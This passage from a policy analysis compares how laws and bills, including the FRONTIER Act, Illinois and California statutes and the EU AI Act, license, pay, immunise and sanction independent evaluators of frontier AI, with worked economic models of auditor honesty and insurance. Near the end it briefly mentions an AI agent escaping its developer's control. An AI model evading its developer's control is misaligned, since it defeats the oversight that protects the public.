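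The IVO's lead partner must certify that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. If the developer restricted what the IVO could see, the report must describe the restriction. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to suspend the model. Illinois auditors have no duty to warn anyone if they find such a risk.

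The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This second, independent measurement can serve as a back-check on whether the first evaluator reported truthfully. The back-check would work best if a different IVO did it, which the bill permits but does not require.

#### Penalties for the developer and the IVO

A very large developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Refusing an IVO access for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The bill also forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting anything material in a report, but it sets no fine for doing so.

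An IVO can lose its licence instead. The Under Secretary must revoke it if, among other things, the IVO's plan was misleading, it has lost its independence, its methods have become obsolete or the models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. An IVO that knowingly lies to the Commerce Department could also be prosecuted, since that is a crime under general federal law.

An IVO can keep its licence after a verified model fails if it shows that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make the fix. This gives the IVO a reason to report faults in writing. It might also encourage long lists of minor warnings, but a vague warning is not enough because the IVO has to recommend a fix that would have worked.

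The last ground for revocation may still be hard to use unless a catastrophe happens. Until then, officials would need their own expertise to show that the IVO's estimates were wrong, so Weil's objection applies.

### The June draft and the effect on state law

Obernolte's bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft listed Representative Lori Trahan as a co-sponsor, but the July text lists only Obernolte. Under the June draft, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have needed a licensed IVO to audit its compliance and judge its safeguards. The July bill reserves licensed evaluators for a much smaller group.

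The July exception for an IVO that has flagged a fault is a clear improvement on the June draft. Without it, an honest IVO could have lost its licence because its client ignored its warning, and careful evaluators would have had good reason to avoid the riskiest developers, which need them most.

The July bill does less than the June draft to preserve lawsuits against developers. The June draft would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but it expressly preserved every remedy under state common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. It would also have expired after three years. The July bill has no expiry date and does not mention common-law remedies. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it would leave in place generally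 applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

Negligence law applies to everyone, so the bookshop owner's suit against Halden would very likely survive. A suit would be less certain to survive if the claimant argued that a careful developer would have commissioned an outside audit for catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that a ruling accepting this argument would be a state "requirement" about auditing, which the bill forbids. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court treated common-law duties as "requirements" under a different statute. The bill's exception for general laws probably answers the developer's objection, but restoring the sentence from the June draft would avoid the dispute.

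The Illinois audit rule is an obvious target of the July bill. Illinois could argue that a duty it created in 2026 is not "new", and the courts would have to decide. The state's emergency management agency can let a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead of the Illinois rule, provided that law requires outside audits at least as demanding. California's framework and Connecticut's pilot are voluntary for developers, so the bill would probably not affect them.

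### California

California gives evaluators a form of state approval but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A designated IVO must be free of control by the company it assesses. It may charge that company a reasonable market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The law has no rules on what the company must let the IVO see, so the two would settle this by contract.

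An IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that bear on its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any company. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and weak cybersecurity, among other things. The law sets no fine for a bad evaluation.

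The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but their employers all have an interest in standards that are easy to meet, though rivalry between the companies might limit this a little.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed the bill's legal reward for developers in two stages: they first weakened the complete defence for certified AI to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, then dropped the presumption. In January 2026, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named Fathom as the bill's source. By then the bill had become a plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs) under a new standards commission, but the commission was later dropped as well.

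A short remaining clause covers lawsuits over harm from an AI system. Under it, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the rule for ordinary evidence of care. Read literally, the clause makes the existence of an audit relevant but does not specify how much weight a court should give the audit's findings. It also does not require the auditor to be a designated IVO, so a developer could get the same benefit from any auditor who followed the standard.

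The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The Government Operations Agency will run the registry, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The 2025 version of the bill would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct. Customers and judges can use a registry to confirm that an auditor exists and has accepted certain rules. Its value beyond that depends on how readily the agency investigates complaints.

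### Proposals with less oversight

Virginia's lawmakers have so far gone only as far as a study, through HB 797.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's report that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

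A fair argument against licensing is that a slow or politically motivated agency could keep good evaluators out, and the field has so few qualified people that every refusal would matter. But without licensing, the government could not punish an evaluator by revoking its licence, and the evaluator would mainly have to fear lawsuits and a loss of reputation, as Corvid did. Anthropic has an obvious interest in whether evaluators need licences, because it would be one of the companies choosing an evaluator under its own bill.

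### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU has for decades used private certifiers, called notified bodies, for products such as lifts and medical devices. Member states designate them, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, extends the system to some AI. Most high-risk AI systems don't need a notified body. A company that sells software for hiring, marking exams or scoring credit applications checks its own system against the act's requirements and declares that it complies.

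The EU AI Act requires an outside certifier (a "notified body") mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and for AI in products that already need one under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Biometric providers can assess themselves instead if they have fully applied official technical standards that cover the act's requirements. General-purpose models don't need a notified body, but the European Commission can evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

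The provider normally chooses its notified body and pays the fees. The notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It must not help design or market high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgment. The act takes the choice away from the provider only when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside certification. A public authority then does the assessment.

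The AI Act also makes it harder for a provider to look for a more lenient notified body. A provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and a notified body that refuses or withdraws a certificate must tell the others. Neither the Illinois act nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent. The Illinois act does not stop a developer that expects a bad report from replacing its auditor before the report is finished and not telling the next one why.

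Notified bodies can examine the data the provider used to train and test the system, and can run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. They can also ask for the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if they have exhausted other reasonable ways of checking the system.

If a notified body breaks the rules, the national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, and can make it cancel certificates that it should not have issued. If the authority withdraws the designation, the body's other certificates stay valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the certified systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Connecticut's pilot does not specify what happens in this situation.

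The AI Act also allows fines on the evaluator, which none of the American texts above do. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A notified body with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €300,000.

The AI Act requires a notified body to carry liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability. The insurance matters only if someone can sue the body, and the Act leaves that question to other law. In other industries, people injured by certified products have had mixed success suing the certifiers.

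### Should evaluators be immune from lawsuits?

The FRONTIER Act takes nearly the opposite approach to Europe's. It would make a licensed IVO immune from claims for loss when a catastrophic risk materialises in a model the IVO has assessed. The June draft had almost the same rule. The immunity would not protect ordinary compliance auditors or the developer.

The only exception is for people whom the IVO kills or seriously injures through wilful misconduct. They would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects companies making vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have done all of the following:

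- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- known that it had no legal or factual justification;
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit.

An IVO that was merely reckless would not be liable, nor would one that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance. The claimant would also have to get past an early motion to dismiss before demanding the IVO's documents, which is where evidence of a wrongful purpose would usually be. A business that lost only property could not sue the IVO. The developer could not recover its losses from the IVO either, even though it would know best what the IVO had missed.

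There are good reasons to give evaluators some protection. Catastrophes under the bill start at about $1 billion of damage, and few evaluators could survive a claim of that size or find an insurer willing to cover it. Good firms might stay out of the market, or agree to assess only the safest developers. Fear of lawsuits could also lead them to write vague reports. Evaluators also do not build or release the model, so it seems reasonable for the developer to bear most of the cost.

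Immunity would also take little money from victims relative to their losses. An evaluator with $20 million of assets and $30 million of insurance can pay at most $50 million, or 5% of the smallest property catastrophe that the bill covers. Beyond that amount it is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay what a court could order. Victims would therefore depend mainly on the developer even without immunity.

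The stronger argument against immunity is that liability affects behaviour before an accident. Losing $50 million would still ruin the evaluator's owners, so they would have reason to be careful. An insurer with $30 million at stake would want to know how the evaluator tests models, who pays it and whether it has ever failed a client's model. With immunity, nobody but the government would have a financial reason to ask these questions, and it might hesitate to close one of only two or three licensed firms.

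The immunity also, oddly, covers large disasters but not smaller harms. An IVO would be immune if its careless work contributed to a $2 billion disaster, even though preventing disasters on that scale is why the bill requires an IVO. Ordinary negligence law would still apply if the same carelessness contributed to a $200,000 flood.

The vaccine law is also an imperfect model because when Congress limited lawsuits over emergency vaccines, it set up a fund to compensate people with serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act has no such fund. Victims could still sue the developer, which will be one of the richest companies in the world, but they would have to prove their case under ordinary law, and a catastrophe could cost more than even a rich company can pay.

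A cap on damages would deal with most of the supporters' worries. German law caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence and sets no limit for gross negligence. A similar cap for IVOs, combined with compulsory insurance, would give insurers a maximum loss on which to base premiums while still leaving evaluators with something to lose. A lawsuit against an evaluator would not fully compensate anyone after a catastrophe, with or without a cap.

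### The texts compared

The last column covers only what the evaluator itself faces, not the developer's penalties.

| Text | Selection | Payment | Access | Disclosure | Sanction on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developer chooses; no licence needed | Developer pays; fee cannot depend on results | Necessary materials; developer may restrict notes and copying | Developer first; state and public get redacted copies | None in the act; ordinary lawsuits remain possible |
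| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developer chooses; no licence needed | Developer pays; fee cannot depend on results | Materials, staff and systems; developer may restrict notes and copying | Developer first; public gets a redacted copy; unclear whether government gets a full one | None in the bill; ordinary lawsuits remain possible |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Very large developer chooses a licensed IVO | Left mostly to regulations | Materials, staff and systems; IVO must report any limits | Government and developer at the same time; public gets a redacted copy | Loss of licence, unless it flagged the fault; immune from most suits over catastrophes |
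| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Developer with over $500 million in revenue chooses a licensed IVO | Left mostly to regulations | Materials, staff and systems; IVO must report any limits | IVO reports directly to government | Loss of licence, even if it flagged the fault; immune from most suits over catastrophes |
| California SB 813 (law) | Voluntary; state designates IVOs | Developer may pay market rates; fee cannot depend on results | Left to contract | IVO reports yearly on its methods and funding, not its findings | Suspension or loss of designation |
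| EU AI Act (law) | Provider usually chooses a notified body; most AI systems need none | Provider pays; strict independence rules | Data, documents and tests; the model itself as a last resort | Notified bodies share refusals with one another and the authorities | Suspension, loss of designation or fines; must carry insurance |

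## What economic theory predicts about evaluators

Suppose Halden, the invented company behind the bookshop flood, now builds frontier AI models, and Corvid's testers have found a serious fault in its latest model. Corvid can report the fault and perhaps lose Halden's business, or play it down and perhaps face punishment later. The laws and bills compared above change what Corvid stands to lose from each choice, and a small economic model can show by how much. The figures for both companies are again invented.

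### What a favourable report is worth to the developer

A favourable report is worth roughly

*s* × *p* × *D*

to the developer, where *s* is the share of its liability that the report removes, *p* is the chance that the model causes harm, and *D* is the damages a court would award. If a report removes 40% of Halden's liability, the chance of harm is 2% and damages would be $500 million, the report is worth 40% × 2% × $500 million, or $4 million. Halden would pay this much even for a report that taught it nothing. Under a full shield the same report would be worth $10 million.

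The formula assumes that Halden could pay the damages. If the harm exceeded the value of Halden's assets, *D* would equal only that value.

### When the evaluator stays honest

Corvid has a financial reason to report the fault if

*q* × min(*S*, *W*) ≥ *r* × *F*.

The left side is what Corvid expects to lose by lying. *q* is the chance that someone discovers and proves the lie, *S* is the sanction, and *W* is Corvid's wealth, including the value of any licence it holds. The formula uses the smaller of *S* and *W* because Corvid can't lose more than it has. The right side is what Corvid expects to gain. *r* is how much a lenient report raises its chance of keeping Halden as a client, and *F* is the profit on future fees from Halden.

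Suppose Halden would rehire Corvid 90% of the time after a lenient report and 40% of the time after a harsh one, so *r* is 0.5. With $3 million of future fees at stake, the temptation is $1.5 million. If Corvid is worth $5 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, its expected loss from lying is only $0.5 million. Raising the fine to $50 million would not increase that expected loss, because Corvid would still have only $5 million to lose.

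A licence can be worth more than the firm's other assets. The table includes a second evaluator, whose only penalty would be losing a licence worth $9 million.

| Evaluator | Chance of discovery | Most it can lose | Expected loss from lying | Gain from lying | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed, worth $5 million | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Unlicensed, worth $5 million | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | Only just |
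| Licence worth $9 million | 10% | $9 million | $0.9 million | $1.5 million | No |
| Licence worth $9 million | 20% | $9 million | $1.8 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Assigned by a regulator, worth $5 million | 10% | $5 million | $0.5 million | $0 | Yes |

In the last row, Halden cannot choose its evaluator, so *r* is zero and even a small risk of punishment is enough. Economists tested random assignment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. But random assignment does not make an evaluator work hard. If skipping half its tests saved Corvid $0.6 million and carried a 10% chance of losing $5 million, Corvid would skip them.

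Lawmakers who want to leave the choice with developers can instead raise *q*, the chance that a false report is discovered. If a regulator had a second evaluator repeat one in three assessments, and that evaluator caught 90% of false reports, *q* would be 30%. That would be just enough to keep the $5 million firm honest, but it would require repeating a third of all assessments.

The evaluator's gain from leniency can also grow. A lenient report is worth $4 million to Halden, so Halden could offer Corvid up to that much, for example through a generous consulting contract. Deterring the evaluator with the $9 million licence would then require a 44% chance of discovery. If damages doubled to $1 billion, a lenient report would be worth $8 million and the required chance would be 89%. Greater developer liability does not by itself increase what the evaluator can lose.

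This model leaves out conscience, and many testers would report the fault whatever the consequences for themselves. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator can avoid hiring those testers.

### When liability makes developers want the truth

The value of an accurate evaluation depends on what Halden can do with the findings. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault, and a faulty model has a 20% chance of causing the $500 million harm. The overall chance of harm is still 2%, so Halden's expected liability is $10 million. Fixing the fault costs $20 million.

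A lenient report is worthless to Halden, the developer, if it has no effect on liability. An accurate private test is worth $8 million, because Halden can replace its $10 million expected liability with a one-in-ten chance of paying for the $20 million fix, an expected cost of $2 million. If damages doubled, the test would be worth $18 million, so greater liability makes Halden want a more accurate evaluator.

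If a favourable report removes all liability, a lenient one saves Halden $10 million and avoids the cost of the fix. The accurate test still saves only $8 million, so Halden prefers the lenient evaluator. If a favourable report removes only 40% of liability, the lenient one saves $4 million and Halden prefers the accurate test again. In this example, Halden's preference switches when a favourable report removes 80% of liability.

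This is encouraging for laws that give reports only modest weight in court, but only if the fix is cheap. If fixing the fault required a delay costing $60 million, the accurate test would save only $4 million, and 40% protection would be enough to make the lenient report just as attractive. Delaying a frontier model could easily cost more than $60 million.

Halden could also buy a private test from one firm and a lenient public report from another. Suppose the private test finds a fault that would cost $80 million to fix. Without legal protection, releasing the faulty model would carry $100 million of expected liability, so Halden would fix it. If legal protection cut the expected liability by 40%, to $60 million, Halden would release the model without fixing it. Legislators can limit this by withdrawing the protection from developers that knew about a fault, as Connecticut's exception for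 reckless developers partly does.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a related problem without evaluators. In the model, a professional decides whether to use an AI system that may harm other people, but cannot see how much the developer has spent on making it accurate. Only liability gives the developer a reason to spend. Making the professional liable instead is better only when human checking of the system's output is critical.

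This result depends on the spending being hidden. De Chiara and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Hay and Spier (2005), in which making users liable is enough if they can afford the damages and can see the manufacturer's precautions. A trustworthy evaluator would make precautions easier to see. A landlord who had to pay for a neighbour's flood would then have good reason to compare agents before buying one.

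Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998), a survey of the literature, describes an argument by Jennifer Arlen about firms that monitor their own employees. Monitoring prevents some misconduct, but it also produces evidence that can prove the firm liable for the misconduct it doesn't prevent. If the second effect is larger, the firm may not monitor at all. Halden's lawyers faced much the same problem when they considered what the bookshop's owner could demand in discovery.

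Arlen and Kraakman considered three remedies. Lawmakers can prevent the findings of a company's own investigation from being used against it, as some do with a privilege for environmental audits. They can reduce the penalty for a company that investigates, by enough that investigating never leaves it worse off. Or they can punish the failure to investigate separately, while keeping the company strictly liable for the harm. The last remedy seems best suited to AI developers, because victims keep the right to compensation and developers cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant. Courts would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

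### Shopping for a favourable report

Developers can get misleading reports even from honest evaluators. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one test. A developer that commissions three independent tests and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass. If the tests were more accurate, so that an unsafe model passed only 5% of the time, the chance would be 14%.

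Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a theory of credit ratings around this effect in 2009. Their rating agencies report truthfully, but issuers (the companies selling investments) choose which ratings to publish. Ratings differ more when the investment is complex, so issuers gain more by shopping for a good one. The theory assumes that investors do not account for unpublished ratings. A reader who knew that Halden had commissioned three tests and published one would trust the published one less.

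*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds rating agencies that can lie. An agency posts a fee, examines an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays the fee only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others trust the rating. If the agency rated a bad investment as good and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency's future ratings.

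The agency inflates its rating whenever the fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. Corvid makes the same comparison, but here investors do the punishing. Inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting, when defaults are rare and when an issuer brings the agency a lot of business. Better tests could increase or reduce inflation, because they make a good rating more valuable to trusting investors but also make a lie easier to expose. If a lone agency inflates its ratings, society is worse off than with no agency at all, because trusting investors put too much money into bad investments. Similarly, Halden's landlord might have kept control of the boiler if Corvid had never written a report.

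Surprisingly, two rating agencies can be worse than one. A second rating could give investors more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance to find a favourable one. Two agencies are worse under many conditions in the basic model, and always worse in an extended version where the value of a reputation depends on future business. This raises a concern about Clark and Hadfield's plan, which relies on competition between private regulators.

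It does not prove that licensing a single evaluator is best, because the result depends heavily on the issuer's power to hide an unwelcome rating. In earlier work on banks that advise customers about the banks' own products, the same three economists found that competition made advice more honest because banks needed to set their products apart. Competition between evaluators could help similarly if customers could recognise a better evaluator.

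Bolton and colleagues also tested reforms. Making issuers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it, but issuers can still shop around for the best rating. Regulators therefore also need to make issuers disclose every rating they request. With its fee guaranteed, an agency may put less effort into its methods, so someone may need to inspect those too.

The Illinois act's ban on results-based fees covers only part of this remedy. The model also assumes that an agency cares only about the current fee and its reputation with investors. Corvid would still hope for another contract from Halden even if it received its fee upfront.

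When refusals are hidden, a company can also apply to the strictest certifier first and then try more lenient ones, as Farhi, Lerner and Tirole found in a model of certifiers with different standards. The EU makes this harder by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

### Making the evaluator answer for the harm

Lawmakers could try to raise *S* by making evaluators liable when a model they approved causes harm. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, used in addition to punishing the wrongdoer directly. Kraakman thought it made sense only if four conditions held: ordinary penalties fail to deter the misconduct, the market gives gatekeepers too little reason to stop it, gatekeepers can stop it reliably even if the wrongdoer looks for another gatekeeper,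 and the law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI evaluators have particular trouble meeting the third condition. Under a voluntary scheme, Halden can release its model without Corvid's approval. Even Illinois, which requires developers to hire an auditor, gives the auditor no power to stop a release. An evaluator who cannot stop a release is a gatekeeper only to the extent that customers, insurers or officials refuse to deal with a developer that lacks a good report.

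Liability also makes evaluators charge more, and the higher price may drive away careful clients while careless ones stay, according to *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003). Suppose an assessment costs $3 million, one developer in five is careless, and each careless client brings the evaluator $5 million of expected legal claims. If the evaluator can't tell its clients apart, it must charge everyone $4 million. A careful developer that values the report at $3.5 million will leave. Once only careless developers remain, the price rises to $8 million, and they will keep paying if the report is worth $9 million to them.

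This outcome depends on the evaluator failing to tell its clients apart, but Hamdani points out that liability also gives the evaluator a reason to monitor them. The outcome also depends on whether developers can leave, as they can in Connecticut and California, where verification is voluntary. A large developer covered by the Illinois audit rule would have to pay the higher price, which is probably small compared with its revenue.

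The legal scholar Andrew Tuch concedes in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) that gatekeeper liability depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. He still supports a proposal to make gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing, and suggests encouraging those working on the same deal to share what they know. Frontier developers often give different evaluators different parts of a model's risks to examine, so each may see only a small part of a problem. Confidentiality agreements could easily stop them from combining their findings.

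#### Evaluators with little to lose

An evaluator's limited wealth also affects how carefully it works. Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that people too poor to pay what a court could order ("judgment-proof") take too little care. Suppose an extra test would cost Corvid $1 million and cut the chance of the $500 million harm from 2% to 1%. The test would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. But Corvid can lose at most $5 million. If it had to pay whenever harm occurred, the test would reduce its expected loss by only 1% of that, or $50,000.

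A negligence rule works a little better here. If Corvid would owe nothing after a careful test, running the test removes the whole 2% chance of losing $5 million, which is worth $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell made this general argument for judging people with limited assets by a negligence standard, as Kraakman notes in the 1998 survey. Corvid's incentive is still only a tenth of what the test costs.

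Halden has far more to lose than Corvid. If Halden bore the full $500 million, the extra test would save it $5 million, so it would gladly pay Corvid $1 million to run the test. This is a good reason to keep most of the liability on the developer and to worry about rules that let a certificate remove it. The argument depends on whether Halden can judge that Corvid did the work properly, and a company with its own AI researchers probably can.

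An evaluator's wealth also acts as a bond that it forfeits if its work turns out to be poor. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models an audit fee as payment for both the information in the audit and a possible claim on the auditor's wealth if the audit was substandard. Richer auditors can offer a more valuable claim. Among AI evaluators, this favours large accounting firms over small groups of specialists, even though the specialists may understand the models better.

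The bond also depends on rules that keep the money in the firm. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) predicts that once auditors can form limited liability companies, the wealthiest will do so and move wealth out of them. If Corvid's owners paid themselves $4 million of its $5 million, a 10% chance of punishment would mean an expected loss of only $100,000. Capital requirements or compulsory insurance would limit this problem. With insurance, however, the insurer would bear much of the loss, and Corvid's owners would pay mainly through a deductible or higher premiums.

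John Coffee, a law professor, suggested making gatekeepers other than lawyers strictly liable up to a multiple of their highest recent annual revenue from the client. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes this as turning gatekeepers into insurers with a cap. The proposal is useful because the sanction grows with the client's importance. If Corvid's $3 million of future fees from Halden came in at $1 million a year, Corvid would need to risk 7.5 times its annual fee at a 20% chance of discovery. At a 10% chance, it would need to risk 15 times the fee, or $15 million, which is three times everything it owns.

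Another solution combines strict liability for auditors with contingent fees and fairly priced insurance. Feess and Nell (1998) showed that this can give both an auditor and the manager of the audited company the right incentives when nobody can observe how hard either works. The result assumes that an insurer can price the risk, which would be hard for frontier AI.

The expected sanction also depends on how courts treat claims against evaluators. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2020) examined shareholder suits against American auditors since a 1995 law that restricted such suits. Fewer suits were filed per year, courts were dismissing more of them, and settlements had declined in recent years. Better audits could not explain the whole decline, so the paper looked at Supreme Court decisions that narrowed auditors' liability. The FRONTIER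 Act's immunity would go further for AI evaluators by removing most lawsuits over catastrophes.

### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

One counterargument is that an evaluator sells credibility, so it has much to lose by lying. If Corvid had 20 clients each paying $3 million, a lenient report for Halden might protect $3 million in fees while risking the other $57 million. Legal scholar Stephen Choi argued in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that contract alone should often give certifiers enough reason to screen products accurately, while accepting that markets may fail.

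This reply is strong when faults are discovered quickly, the evaluator has many clients, and the people who rely on its reports decide whether it gets more work. A laboratory that certified dangerous toasters might hear about fires within months, and shops could stop stocking toasters with its mark.

Frontier AI evaluators are badly placed on each of these points. Suppose a false report could be exposed only by a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening. Corvid's reputation would then have to be worth $150 million to outweigh a $1.5 million gain from filing one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one client is serious. The developer also decides who gets the next contract, even though customers and neighbours bear much of the risk.

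Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a lone rating agency may report accurately until it is trusted, then profit from that trust by selling inflated ratings. Its incentive to report honestly is weaker when more of its income comes from rating complex products. A few honest reports from a new AI evaluator are therefore weak evidence that it will stay honest when it has a large contract to protect.

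An evaluator may even want a different reputation with each audience. *Compliance Gatekeepers*, by Eckstein and Shapira, studies the law firms, accountants and consultants that companies hire to check whether they obey the law. These firms want the public to think them diligent, but may want the managers who hire them to think them lenient. Managers benefit from both reputations. Prosecutors and courts give a company credit for hiring a respected outsider. The managers can also say that they relied on the outsider's advice, while the outsider can say that it relied on the managers' information.

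Lawsuits do little to break this arrangement. According to Eckstein and Shapira, a claimant in the United States usually needs evidence of bad faith before the case can proceed, and that evidence is mostly in internal documents. Shareholders who may want to sue can't see those documents, and the managers who have them don't want the outsider to reveal the managers' secrets in court. Eckstein and Shapira would give companies credit for using outside experts only if the experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to work more openly. They would also cap damages to avoid frightening good firms away.

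Their argument mostly concerns managers who harm their own shareholders. The bookshop owner's problem is different because Halden's shareholders might also be happy with a lenient evaluator if she bore the loss. Better corporate governance would not help her much, but public test results would, because outsiders could use them to find a bad report before an accident.

### Letting insurers hire the evaluators

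Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and letting the insurers arrange the assessments. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money on claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a rival. In the model above, the evaluator's future fees would therefore come from an insurer that wants accurate assessments. If Corvid called a faulty model safe, an insurer might sell $100 million of cover at a price that assumed a 2% chance of a claim when the real chance was 20%. On average, it would lose $18 million on such a policy, so it would have good reason to replace Corvid.

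Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who stood to lose money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but it earned its authority in the decades when it answered to insurers. Weil's modern example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by car insurers. Among other things, it rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers pay when their customers injure pedestrians, so they want accurate ratings even if the buyer does not care.

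Both examples support the idea that an organisation paying for accidents will want to know how to prevent them. But electrical fires and car crashes are common, so insurers could quickly check a laboratory's opinions against the claims they received. Carmakers also do not choose the institute or buy their customers' insurance from it. A frontier developer would choose its own insurer and could still look for one that asked few questions. Under Weil's plan, an insurer that accepted such a client would at least be risking its own money.

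Policies would cover a developer's whole business and normally last a year. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's parameters, would trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to decide which models were safe. The developer would get no immunity, so the bookshop's owner could still sue it.

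#### The limit at catastrophic losses

An insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of capital covers a developer whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer can lose only its capital, so its expected loss is $1 million. Its incentive to reduce the risk is therefore a thousandth of what it would be if it could pay for all the harm.

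Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect such risks, and that an insurer has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor does. As a comparison, Weil notes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any private insurer could cover. The plan would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses.

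Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better security against model theft and closer monitoring of agents, reduce both small and large losses. This is plausible for an agent that escapes its developer's control but less convincing for biological weapons. An insurer worried about small losses such as burst pipes and unwanted purchases has little reason to check whether a model gives expert help to terrorists, unless its policy also covers a significant amount of that harm.

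#### Would insurers do the job well?

The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* supports compulsory insurance on balance but lists many ways it could go wrong. An insured developer has less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays part of any loss. It may run shallower tests, release riskier models, or choose safeguards that are easy to show an insurer over those that prevent harm. Insurers can counter this with long-standing tools such as deductibles, higher premiums after an accident, and inspections of the precautions the developer promised to take.

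These tools work only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. The memo gives the example of two laboratories in the same price category, only one of which tests rigorously and releases models gradually. If their expected annual losses were $2 million and $10 million and both paid $6 million, the careful laboratory would subsidise the careless one. Loss records for AI are scarce and models change quickly, so insurers may fall back on crude measures such as revenue. Weil replies that insurers have priced unfamiliar risks before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors, and can charge more when they are unsure. Such a surcharge would also reward developers that let evaluators see more.

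Thousands of customers may use the same version of an AI model, so one bad update could lead to claims from all of them at once. The memo compares this to the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024, which affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that its insured losses could reach $1.5 billion.

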